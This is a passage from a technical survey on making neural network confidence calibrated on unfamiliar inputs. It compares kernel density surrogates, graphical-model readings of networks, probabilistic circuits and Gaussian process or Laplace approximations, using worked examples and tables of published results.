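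This matters because a density depends on the units of the features and the constant doesn't. Doubling every feature divides a density over $D$ features by $2^D$. With 256 features that is a factor of about $10^{77}$, enough to make a surrogate that relies on its vote for ordinary photographs return the class prior for all of them instead. An engineer should therefore choose the constant after fixing the scale of the features, and check confidence on held-out ordinary inputs before looking at any OOD ones.

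High dimensions cause a related difficulty. A typical point drawn from a 256-dimensional Gaussian has a density less than $10^{-55}$ times the peak, so a ratio that would indicate an extreme outlier in one dimension is normal there. Dey and colleagues reply to this objection that the density still falls steadily with distance from the centre. This is true, so the surrogate ranks distances correctly within a region, but it doesn't determine the distance at which the constant should outweigh the density.

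The published formula may also make some Gaussians too narrow. If a region holds a single training point, the formula leaves a variance of just $\lambda$, which is $10^{-6}$ in the tabular experiments, or a standard deviation of 0.001. An ordinary test input that differed from the training point by 0.02 in each feature would then be 20 standard deviations away in every dimension and would get the class prior. Gaussians that narrow would be unlikely to produce the good results on ordinary data, so the software probably widens them in a way the formula doesn't show. Anyone building a KDN would do better to start from the code than from the equations.

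Fitting is fast at moderate sizes. With 10,000 training points and a network of 40,000 units, it took about 200 seconds on a laptop, and the time grew in proportion to the number of units. Dey and colleagues put the time for outlier exposure at about an hour on graphics processors and that for ACET at about two days.

The number of training points is the harder limit, because the method compares every training point with every other. For 50,000 images, it computes 2.5 billion similarities, which take up 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. The full ImageNet, which Dey and colleagues considered too computationally demanding to try, has 14 million images and would require about 200 trillion. The finished surrogate must also store a centre and a set of widths for every region that contains data. Dey and colleagues suggest merging neighbouring regions to save space, but haven't tested how this affects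 calibration.

### Kernel densities without the constant

Other researchers have also replaced a network's last step with kernel densities, for a different purpose. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2022), in *Taking a Step Back with KCal*, set out to improve calibration on ordinary inputs. Their method, KCal, takes the features from the network's second-to-last layer, trains a small additional network to compress them (usually to 32 numbers or fewer), and compares a new input with a set of labelled examples held back for the purpose:

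$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = k} \phi(x_i, x)}{\sum_i \phi(x_i, x)}$$

The kernel $\phi$ is large when two inputs have similar compressed features, so the probability of "cat" is the cats' share of the total similarity.

Lin and colleagues aim for accurate probabilities for every class, a stricter standard than ECE, which measures only the top class. In their medical recordings, temperature scaling made the network's top confidence accurate but left its probabilities for "seizure" badly off. Across several datasets, KCal had lower calibration error and better Brier scores than the methods they compared it with. KDN's tests on ordinary data used ECE, so they don't show whether the probabilities of the other classes are accurate.

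KCal has no added constant, and its predictions can become more confident as an input moves away from the data. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, an input at distance 1 from the only cat example and distance 2 from the only dog example is given an 82% probability of "cat". If the input moves away until the cat is at distance 10 and the dog at 11, both similarities are minute, but the cat's is about 36,000 times the dog's, so the probability of "cat" rises to 99.997%. A surrogate made of bell-shaped densities can therefore be as overconfident far from its data as a ReLU network.

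KCal guarantees a bound on its calibration error for a finite number of examples. The guarantee assumes that every class's density stays above some positive minimum. No density can do that over an unlimited space, so the guarantee covers only a limited region of features where every class is reasonably common, and it does not apply to inputs outside that region. The bound also tightens slowly. With 32 features and the smoothest densities it allows, halving the bound takes roughly $2^{34}$, or 17 billion, times as many examples.

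The fix for KDN would also work for KCal. Adding $cP(k)$ to the numerator and $c$ to the denominator makes KCal's predictions return to the class prior when all the similarities are small compared with $c$. If this version matched KDN's OCE on the same features, the network's regions and activation paths would be contributing little, and an engineer could use the simpler method.

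## Reading a network as a graphical model

A kernel density surrogate discards what the network computes inside each region. Another approach keeps the network's units and weights but treats every hidden unit as a random variable, which turns the network into a graphical model. Li and colleagues give the most exact version, an infinite tree-structured model. Their main theorem implies that this version can't improve calibration, so any gain has to come from a model that departs from the exact one.

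### Hidden units as random variables

A Bayesian network is a set of random variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a distribution that depends only on its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. The joint distribution is the product

$$P(V_1, \dots, V_n) = \prod_i P(V_i \mid \text{parents of } V_i)$$

A Markov network connects its variables with undirected edges. Each edge or group of linked variables has a table of non-negative numbers, and the probability of any combination of values is proportional to the product of the matching table entries. In the Markov networks that Li and colleagues use, an edge of weight $w$ between two binary variables contributes a factor of $e^w$ if both are on and 1 otherwise.

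Many older neural networks use sigmoid units, which output $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. The output lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the probability that a binary variable is 1, given its parents. Reading every unit this way turns the neural network into a Bayesian network with the same structure.

The two usually give different answers, though. In the Bayesian network, a hidden unit is either on or off. In the neural network's forward pass (the ordinary computation from input to output), the unit passes on its probability, as if it could be 50% on. Suppose a hidden unit has a 0.5 probability of being on and connects to the output "cat" with a weight of 10, and the output adds a constant of −2. The forward pass gives $\sigma(10 \times 0.5 - 2) = \sigma(3)$, or 95%. In the Bayesian network, the probability of "cat" is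 $\sigma(-2)$, or 12%, when the unit is off and $\sigma(8)$, or 99.97%, when it is on, for an average of 56%.

So this Bayesian network is a surrogate whose predictions differ from its source network's. Exact inference in it takes a lot of computation, because 100 hidden units have about $10^{30}$ combinations of on and off, although sampling takes less when only the inputs are known. More importantly, the weights were trained for the forward pass, so there is no particular reason to trust the 56% more than the 95%. Li and colleagues therefore look for a different graphical model, in which the forward pass is exact inference.

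### Copying the network into a tree

They build it in two steps:

1. Unroll the network into trees. If a hidden unit feeds three units in the next layer, make three copies of it, each with a single child and its own copy of everything upstream. The copies have the same weights but can take different values. (Copies of an input all share its observed value.)
2. Working back from the output, replace every other node with $L$ copies, again including everything upstream, and divide the weight on each copied edge by $L$.

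The number of copies grows by a factor of $L$ with every layer, so at $L = 1{,}000$, a unit three layers before the output has at least a billion copies.

Take any node $H$ with observed parents $g_j$ and hidden parents that are each on with probability $p_i$, and let $w_j$ and $\theta_i$ be the original weights. A hidden parent now contributes $\theta_i/L$ for each of its copies that is on, which adds up to $\theta_i$ times the fraction of copies that are on. As $L$ grows, that fraction settles at $p_i$. This is the intuition behind the theorem on matching probabilities:

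$$P(H = 1 \mid x) \;\to\; \sigma\Bigl(\sum_j w_j g_j + \sum_i \theta_i\, p_i\Bigr) \quad \text{as } L \to \infty$$

The right-hand side is the neural network's formula for that unit. Therefore, from the inputs upward, every node's probability equals the corresponding unit's output. The formal proof uses the Markov network version and shows that the influence a node receives back from its child also vanishes in the limit. A second theorem shows that the gradients used in training also match.

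Both theorems are for sigmoid units. Li and colleagues sketch an extension to ReLU units, based on an earlier treatment of a ReLU as infinitely many sigmoids with different constants. For other units whose output can exceed 1, the argument requires normalisation. They think modified batch or layer normalisation could approximate it, but leave the analysis to future work.

If a sigmoid network gives an image of a house number a 97% probability of being a cat, exact inference in the infinite tree also gives 97%. The tree matches the network's output on every input, so it has the same calibration, and the same overconfidence, on every distribution. The theorem does give the 97% a precise meaning, as the probability of "cat" in a stated joint distribution. Li and colleagues use the tree to justify a new way of fine-tuning the network, and don't suggest building it.

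### Where a difference can enter

With finitely many copies, the fraction that are on varies by chance. Its mean is $p$ and its variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{L}$$

For a unit with $p = 0.9$, the standard deviation is 0.095 at $L = 10$ and 0.0095 at $L = 1{,}000$. Applied to the example above, where the forward pass gave 95.3%, this noise has the following effect:

| Copies of the hidden unit | Probability of "cat" |
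|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% |
| 10 | 89.8% |
| 100 | 94.7% |
| 1,000 | 95.2% |

The noise lowers the confidence because the sigmoid flattens out near 1, so an upward fluctuation raises the probability less than a downward one of the same size lowers it. Below 50%, the noise raises the probability instead. Roughly symmetric noise therefore pulls the output towards 50%, which would improve the calibration of an overconfident network and worsen that of an underconfident one.

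For OOD inputs, the noise should grow as inputs become less familiar, but nothing in the formula makes it do so. The variance depends on $p$, not on distance from the training data, and it vanishes as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. When an input moves far away in almost any direction, the weighted sums in the first hidden layer become very large or very negative, and those units saturate. At $L = 10$, raising a unit's weighted sum from 2.2 to 10 raises $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99995 and reduces the standard deviation from 0.095 to 0.002. Later layers then receive nearly constant inputs, so their noise levels off as well. A house number that leaves many units near 0.5 would produce a less confident prediction, but one that saturates them could produce less noise than an ordinary photograph of a cat.

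### Fine-tuning with sampled hidden values

Li and colleagues use the finite-$L$ model to fine-tune a trained network by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method borrowed from the physics of moving objects. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. For each training example, run the network forwards with the noise added, which gives every hidden unit a starting value.
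3. Treat the hidden values as the position of a ball on a landscape whose low points are the combinations that best fit both the input and the correct label. Give the ball a random push, simulate its motion in small steps, and accept or reject the place where it ends up according to how much its total energy has changed. Do this for a while before touching the weights.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to make the sampled hidden values and the label more probable.
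5. Alternate between sampling and adjusting for 20 passes through the training data.
6. To make a prediction, sample 1,000 outputs and average them.

Here the label influences the hidden values, whereas in ordinary training the forward pass computes them from the input alone. Each weight is still a single number, unlike in a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights.

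The main experiments used small artificial datasets of 1,000 points. Li and colleagues generated each from a graphical model with four yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one yes-or-no output, so they could compare predictions with the true probabilities. The table shows the mean absolute error, in thousandths, for data from Bayesian networks with small and large weights:

| Weights in the true model | Training passes | Network | Fine-tuned, $L = 10$ | Fine-tuned, $L = 1{,}000$ |
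|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 34.4 | 23.5 | 34.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 186.0 | 196.1 | 184.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 54.9 | 72.6 | 54.6 |

Fine-tuning with $L = 10$ reduced the error in nine of the 14 combinations of dataset and training length and increased it in five. This pattern is consistent with fine-tuning pulling the predictions towards 50%. The pull corrects an overfitted network when small weights keep the true probabilities near 50%, but it increases the error when large weights produce many true probabilities near 0 or 1. Fine-tuning with $L = 1{,}000$ changed very little, so the 20 extra passes can't explain the gain by themselves.

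Stopping training early reduced the error far more than fine-tuning did. With weights of 0.3, the network's error was 6.6 after 100 passes, compared with 23.5 after 1,000 passes followed by fine-tuning.

$L = 10$ worked best, which is also a little awkward for the theory. Li and colleagues model the average of the copies as a bell curve, which they note is valid only for large $L$. For a unit with $p = 0.9$ and $L = 10$, about 15% of that curve lies above 1, which is impossible for a fraction. The improvement looks to me more like the familiar benefit of training with noise than a benefit of the graphical model. Comparing this result with one where the same noise is added only at prediction time would help separate the two explanations.

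They also tested two yes-or-no tasks from Covertype, a real dataset about types of forest, measuring ECE:

| Task | Training passes | Network | Fine-tuned, $L = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 100 | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Label 1 | 1,000 | 10.9% | 6.9% |
| Label 2 | 100 | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| Label 2 | 1,000 | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Each task had 1,000 points, 200 of them for testing. With so few test points, even a perfectly calibrated model can easily show an ECE of several percentage points, and the results have no error bars, so I wouldn't read much into any single row. The experiments also didn't compare against temperature scaling, which takes seconds. On one of the artificial datasets, 1,000 passes of ordinary training took about a minute, while 20 passes of fine-tuning took more than ten minutes. Gibbs sampling, an older method that switches hidden units on or off one at a time, took about 46 minutes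 and beat the original network in only three of the 14 combinations.

None of the experiments, including those in the appendices, tested OOD inputs. Four binary inputs allow only 16 combinations, so the 800 training points in each artificial dataset probably covered most of the combinations that could appear in the test set.

### Models that also describe the inputs

The infinite tree takes the input as given, so an unusual input can't register as unusual. A graphical model that also assigns a probability to the input itself seems more promising. Probabilistic circuits are a popular family of such models, built from three kinds of node:

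- An input node holds a simple distribution over one variable, such as the brightness of a pixel.
- A product node multiplies distributions over separate sets of variables.
- A sum node takes a weighted average of distributions over the same variables.

For example, a circuit for the weight and height of dogs could average two products, one for small breeds and one for large. A single pass from the input nodes to the top node gives the exact probability (or density) of any input. For classification, each class has its own top node, which gives that class's density for use in Bayes' rule.

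Circuits that allow exact inference can still fail to flag most OOD inputs. Exact inference had encouraged the belief that circuits' uncertainty would be reliable. Peharz, Trapp and colleagues (2018), for instance, described their circuits in *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks* as maintaining well-calibrated uncertainties. Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* by training a circuit on house numbers and showing it other kinds of images. They flagged an image as OOD when the entropy of the class probabilities, which is higher when the probabilities are more even, exceeded a threshold. At a threshold that accepted 95% of house numbers, the circuit flagged only 24% of images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

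They also measured the share of OOD images flagged across all thresholds, as an area out of 100. If the thresholds cover every possible entropy, this area is the average entropy on OOD images as a percentage of the maximum. It is therefore more like average confidence than like AUROC, and a model that gave every class the same probability for every image would score 100.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | CINIC (small photographs) | LSUN |
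|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| Fully connected network | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | 17.1 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| Circuit with dropout uncertainty | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| Fully connected network with dropout uncertainty | 80.8 | 95.9 | 80.5 |

The plain circuit was less cautious than one of the ordinary networks and more cautious than the other. These circuits learned directly from the images, so they are not surrogates for either network, but they show that modelling the inputs doesn't by itself make a circuit cautious.

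Bayes' rule in many dimensions helps explain why. A house-number image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If the density for the digit 3 exceeds the density for the digit 8 by an average factor of 1.01 per value, the ratio of the densities is $1.01^{3072}$, or about $2 \times 10^{13}$. The circuit then assigns nearly all the probability to 3, however poorly both densities fit the image.

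Dropout uncertainty, the remedy in the table, measures how much a model's answer changes when random parts of the model are removed. Measuring it in a neural network requires running the network many times, 100 in this experiment. Ventola and colleagues derive formulas that give the mean and variance of a circuit's output in one pass. With a 10% chance of dropping each connection, a sum node whose value comes entirely from one branch has a standard deviation of 33% of its mean, while one that draws equally on ten branches has 11%. The circuit's uncertainty is therefore higher when its answer depends on a few components. Its entropy also rose as they rotated handwritten digits further or corrupted house numbers more severely. Those inputs still have correct labels, so they could have computed ECE, but they reported entropy and accuracy instead.

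### Getting the density into the class probabilities

Bayes' rule uses only the ratios between the class densities, so a factor common to all of them cancels. An image can therefore be a trillion times less probable than anything in the training set without this affecting the class probabilities. The shared Gaussian cancels in the same way in the kernel density surrogate without its constant. Dropout doesn't prevent this, because a common factor also cancels from Ventola and colleagues' formulas for the mean and variance of the class probabilities. Adding a model of the inputs to Li and colleagues' tree likewise wouldn't change the tree's 97%.

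To widen the class probabilities, the density has to be compared with something that doesn't shrink along with it. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) supplies this by modelling two sources of inputs, in-distribution and out-distribution. By the rules of probability,

$$P(y \mid x) = w\,P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{out}}(y \mid x), \qquad w = \frac{\pi\,p_{\text{in}}(x)}{\pi\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

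where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the input densities of the two sources and $\pi$ is the share of inputs expected to be in-distribution. For out-distribution inputs, the class probabilities are close to uniform. The paper uses mixtures of Gaussians for both densities and fits the out-distribution one to a collection of 80 million tiny images, which stands in for all possible images.

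Suppose $\pi$ is one half and $p_{\text{out}}$ is $10^{-50}$ for both a picture of a cat and a picture of a house number. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is $10^{-40}$ for the cat, almost all the weight goes to the classifier's answer. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is $10^{-60}$ for the house number, almost all the weight goes to the uniform distribution, and "cat" gets 10%. As with the kernel density surrogate, an engineer could keep the source network's class probabilities and use the circuit only for the density.

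The method works only if unfamiliar inputs have a low density, and often they don't. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the likelihood paradox, in which a generative model gives OOD inputs a higher likelihood than ordinary ones. They trained a circuit on one class of a dataset and treated the other classes as OOD. Across five datasets of tabular measurements, a threshold on the circuit's likelihood flagged 9.0% of individual OOD inputs and 4.7% of ordinary ones. On handwritten digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, it flagged 49.8% of OOD inputs and 7.9% of ordinary ones. Dropout uncertainty gave almost the same figures.

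Their new method compares likelihoods at many nodes inside the circuit, not just at the top. In the tabular data, it detected 71.6% of batches of ten OOD inputs, but only 4.0% of single OOD inputs. An engineer could use it to learn that a stream of inputs has changed, but not to lower the confidence on one picture. With larger batches, the method also picks up the circuit's own errors, and it raised a false alarm for 82.3% of ordinary batches of 1,000 full-resolution digits.

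Multiplying confidence by density is a cruder way to combine them, and Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, tested something close to it. One of their measures ranks predictions by

$$\Delta = P(c_1, x) - P(c_2, x) = P(x)\,\bigl[P(c_1 \mid x) - P(c_2 \mid x)\bigr]$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two most probable classes. They used 14 tabular datasets and scored each ranking by the average accuracy that remains as the least reliable predictions are removed. For generative forests, a kind of circuit related to random forests, this ranking beat ordinary confidence on 10 of the 14. Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class, were the only models tested under shift, with 50 training examples and 20% of the training features corrupted. There it beat ordinary confidence on only four.

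The weaker results likely arose because rare inputs, such as the 60 kg dog, aren't necessarily hard. The most successful measure under shift, best on nine of the 14 datasets, was instead how far the model's parameters could change before its prediction did. All these scores concern the order of the predictions, so they don't show whether any of the probabilities were calibrated.

### Circuits and Bayesian networks built from existing models

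*Joints in Random Forests* (Correia, Peharz and de Campos, 2020) introduced generative forests by showing that decision trees and random forests can be read as probabilistic circuits with a full joint distribution over inputs and classes. This helps with missing features and outliers. The closest equivalent for neural networks is to fit a circuit to the network's learned features. *Using Sum-Product Networks to Assess Uncertainty in Deep Active Learning* (Zilles and Khosravani, 2022) does this with a convolutional network and uses the circuit's class probabilities to choose which images a person should label next. That requires a useful ranking of images, which a miscalibrated model can provide. The circuit's class probabilities also come from a ratio of densities, so the cancellation applies to them.

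Other researchers extract Bayesian networks. Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*, fit one around a single prediction to explain which features mattered, and derive four rules about how far to trust the prediction. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021) builds one from a network's hidden features over the whole training set. An engineer can then use it as a monitor, either by rebuilding its probability tables from inputs seen in use and comparing them with the originals, or by flagging any single input to which the original tables assign a probability of zero. No training input can be flagged this way. But the check runs beside the source network and does not change the 97%, and it does not flag an input with a tiny but positive probability.

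*Understanding the Distillation Process from Deep Generative Models to Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2023) and *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation* (2022) use deep models to train circuits that are meant to model the inputs better. They don't aim to copy a classifier's confidence, so the word "distillation" can mislead in this field. Better density estimates would still help any surrogate that mixes in a background distribution.

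A newer option is to replace the raw density with a p-value, the probability that an ordinary input would look at least as unusual as this one. *Membership Circuits* (Wittelsbach, Skryagin and colleagues, 2026) computes these values exactly from a circuit and tests them on OOD detection. A p-value always lies between 0 and 1, which avoids having to choose a scale for densities like $10^{-50}$. But it can't simply replace $w$, because p-values for ordinary inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. On average, half the weight would go to the uniform distribution, even for clear photographs of cats. An engineer would need to keep $w$ near 1 for most p-values, lower it only for very small ones, say below 0.01, and then check the calibration on held-out photographs.

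## Gaussian process and other Bayesian surrogates

A graphical model's uncertainty increases on unusual inputs only if the model includes a density over inputs. A Gaussian process compares each new input with the training inputs, so its uncertainty can grow with distance from them without such a density. Whether it grows on an out-of-distribution image, such as a house number, depends on the kernel, which measures the similarity between images. A kernel derived from a trained network measures similarity quite differently from a standard one.

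### Mean and variance

A Gaussian process treats an unknown function's value at each input as a random variable, and the values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. The kernel $k(x,x')$ sets the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a common choice, depends only on the distance between them:

$$k(x,x') = s^2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

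Here $s^2$ is the kernel variance, and the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.

Suppose the training inputs have targets $\mathbf{y}$ that contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the function averages zero before any data come in. The prediction at a new input $x_*$ is then Gaussian, with

$$\text{mean} = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

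where $K$ holds the kernel values between pairs of training inputs and $\mathbf{k}_*$ those between the new input and each training input. The variance starts at $k(x_*,x_*)$, and similar training points reduce it.

With a single training point, a kernel variance of 1, a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the variance at distance $d$ is $1 - e^{-d^2}/1.01$:

| Distance from the training point | Mean, as a share of the target | Variance |
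|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

At a distance of 3, the training point has almost no influence. If the function is the logit of a two-class classifier, a mean of zero gives a probability of 50%, so this surrogate returns to the class prior when the classes are equally common.

In Gaussian process regression with a fixed kernel and noise level, the predictive variance depends on the training inputs but not on the targets. A surrogate fitted to a network's outputs therefore has the same variance at every input as one fitted to the true labels for the same inputs, so distillation itself does not make the surrogate more uncertain on out-of-distribution inputs.

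Engineers usually fit the kernel's settings as well, so the targets can affect the width through those settings. A network's outputs are often smoother than the labels, which favours a longer length scale. Raising the length scale from 1 to 3 in the example lowers the variance at distance 3 from 0.9999 to 0.64. Fitting to the network could therefore lower the surrogate's predicted variance on unfamiliar inputs. Even a correct width would describe uncertainty about the network's output, not about the label.

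### The kernel decides what counts as far

With some kernels, the predictive variance doesn't indicate how far an input is from the training data. For example, a point 3 units from the training point is exactly three periods away under a periodic kernel of period 1. The two points are identical under that kernel, so the variance is 0.01 instead of 0.9999.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, compared the periodic and RBF kernels on data with a repeating pattern. The periodic kernel had a lower test error (0.014 against 0.029, with wide error bars), but only the RBF kernel's uncertainty followed where the data lay, because its variance is roughly a constant minus a kernel density estimate of the inputs. They argue that good generalisation and high OOD uncertainty can therefore conflict. If the pattern continues beyond the data,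 the periodic kernel's low uncertainty there is justified.

They also give a thought experiment that applies to any Bayesian method. Imagine a learner that considers only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule one out, the learner has no uncertainty at any input, however far from the data. Bayesian uncertainty depends on which functions the prior allows, so it grows on unfamiliar inputs only if several of those functions fit the data and disagree there.

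*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) showed that infinitely wide deep networks with random weights are exactly equivalent to Gaussian processes. The activation function determines the kernel. D'Angelo and Henning found that the ReLU kernel is a poor measure of novelty because its prior variance differs from input to input and its values don't behave like a distance. A network of cosine units has a kernel much closer to the RBF kernel. On small problems, networks of ordinary width showed similar uncertainty to their infinite counterparts.

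The paper tests an infinitely wide ReLU model trained on 1,000 images of two kinds of digit. The most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain clothing image, which shows only that the two groups' uncertainties overlap. The paper measures uncertainty throughout as disagreement among plausible functions, which can flag an input without giving a calibrated probability.

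### Turning a trained network into a Gaussian process

An engineer who already has a network can derive a Gaussian process from it by linearising it:

1. Put a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on the trained weights $\hat w$. This is the Laplace approximation. Its covariance $\Sigma$ is narrow in directions where changing the weights would quickly raise the training loss, and wide elsewhere.
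2. Replace the network with its straight-line approximation around those weights, $f(x;w) \approx f(x;\hat w) + J(x)(w-\hat w)$, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ contains the output's derivative with respect to each weight.
3. Read off the distribution of the output. A linear function of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian, here with mean $f(x;\hat w)$ and variance $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$.

With a standard simplification of the loss's curvature, the covariance is

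$$\Sigma = \Bigl(\sum_i J(x_i)^\top \Lambda_i J(x_i) + \delta I\Bigr)^{-1}$$

where $\delta$, the prior precision, states how close to zero the weights should be before any data. Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, proved that this distribution over weights is the exact posterior of a linear model, and so corresponds to Gaussian process regression with the kernel $\delta^{-1}J(x)J(x')^\top$. Up to the factor $\delta^{-1}$, this is the neural tangent kernel. It treats two inputs as similar if small changes in the weights would move the network's outputs for both in the same way. The regression uses artificial targets computed from the network and the labels.

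The labels affect the distribution's width only through training. In a two-class network, $\Lambda_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability the network assigns to one of the classes for training input $i$. It is 0.25 when $p_i$ is 0.5 and about 0.03 when $p_i$ is 0.97, whatever the true label. For a given Jacobian, a training photograph therefore narrows the distribution less when the network is very confident about it.

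Khan and colleagues ran only small experiments. On a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the data, their Gaussian process was more uncertain inside the gap than the alternatives. They also trained a small convolutional network on the digits 0 and 1, and a plot of its predictions for the other eight digits showed no overconfidence. These visual results are encouraging, but they don't include a calibration score on OOD inputs.

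The linearised process keeps the network's output as its mean, so far from the data only the variance can reduce confidence. For two classes, a good approximation to the averaged probability is

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|z|}}, \qquad z = \frac{f(x;\hat w)}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}$$

with $v$ the variance of the logit. A network that gives a house number 97% has a logit of about 3.5. A variance of 1 would lower the confidence to 95%, a variance of 10 to 83% and a variance of 100 to 63%. A variance that rises with distance is therefore not enough. It has to become large compared with the square of the logit.

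### A guarantee and its limits

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that this averaging stops a two-class ReLU network from becoming arbitrarily confident. As an input moves away from the origin, the logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio settles. If only the last layer's weights have a distribution, the confidence in the limit is at most

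$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-b}}, \qquad b = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}$$

where $\mu$ is the vector of average last-layer weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance in any direction of weight space.

This bound is below 100%, but it can be close to it. Take a network with a single ReLU feature, equal to the input $x$, and one last-layer weight with mean 2:

| Variance of the weight | Confidence at $x=1$ | At $x=10$ | In the limit |
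|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ordinary network) | 88.1% | 100.0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 86.2% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 77.7% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| 100 | 57.8% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

Here confidence never falls with distance from the data. The variance only limits how far it rises, and a variance large enough to bring confidence near 50% far from the data also brings it near 50% close to the data. Networks with many weights can do better, because the output for an unusual input may depend on weights that the training data barely constrained.

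Choosing the prior involves the same trade-off. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a wider prior lowers confidence, but note that it also makes predictions underconfident on ordinary data. Tuning the prior only on ordinary validation data wouldn't control behaviour far from that data, so they tuned it to give high likelihood on ordinary images and high uncertainty on uniform noise. Some of the uncertainty on OOD inputs therefore comes from tuning on OOD examples.

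Their image tests had more than two classes, which the theorem doesn't cover. The table gives average confidence in percent. The all-layer version uses a common approximation called Kronecker factoring, and the "scaled noise" is noise images multiplied by 2,000:

| Training set | Test images | Network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 95.4 | 92.8 | 86.5 |
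| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 62.5 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 43.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 98.7 | 98.4 | 17.4 | 61.8 |
| Digits | Digits | 99.2 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 92.9 |
| Digits | Letters | 82.3 | 87.6 | 70.2 | 58.7 |
| Digits | Scaled noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 55.6 |

The Laplace versions were less confident than the network on every OOD set. On house numbers, however, their confidence was still more than 30 points above the class prior, and temperature scaling alone reduced confidence nearly half as much as the last-layer version did. On scaled noise, the last-layer version worked very well for CIFAR-10 but failed completely for digits.

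Some of the reduction in confidence is probably underconfidence. Temperature scaling is fitted to ordinary validation data, so its average confidence should be close to the true accuracy. By that standard, the all-layer version's average confidence is about 9 points too low on CIFAR-10 photographs. In a two-class digit task, average confidence was 100.0% with temperature scaling and 79.4% with last-layer Laplace. The network probably classifies almost all of these images correctly.

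Kristiadi and colleagues also trained networks with a Gaussian process as the last layer. These networks avoided extreme confidence on scaled noise, but when trained on CIFAR-100, they were more confident than the ordinary network on unfamiliar images of house numbers, with an average confidence of 72.7% compared with 53.5%.

### Newer versions

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that linearised networks remain in use and that the most practical versions still treat only the last layer. *laplax* (2025) reports that Laplace methods performed about as well as other uncertainty methods on one 2025 benchmark.

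The user must still choose a prior. Changing the prior precision rescales a linearised network's uncertainty without changing its mean, as *σTransfer* (2026) explains. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) mentions a validation set as one way to select the precision, but if that set holds only ordinary photographs, Kristiadi and colleagues' objection applies. The linear approximation can also be poor far from the training data, as *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns, although it finds that linearised Laplace is often better calibrated than predictions made by passing sampled weights through the full network.

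*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) keeps the network's weights fixed and replaces selected activation functions with Gaussian processes. The method runs training inputs through the network once and stores the values that reach those functions. Each Gaussian process has the original activation function as its prior mean. The stored values match this mean exactly, so the data don't change it, and the network's point predictions stay the same. The variance is small near stored values and grows away from them. To save time, the method compresses the stored values into clusters and uses only the 50 nearest clusters for each new input. It then carries the variance through to the output in a single forward pass.

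In the reported experiments, the method matched or beat strong alternatives in calibration and OOD detection on regression, classification, image segmentation and language modelling. However, a ReLU's output for a given input is known exactly, so the process's variance measures distance from the stored values and treats it as uncertainty. Whether this gives the right probability for an image of a house number depends on the kernel's settings.

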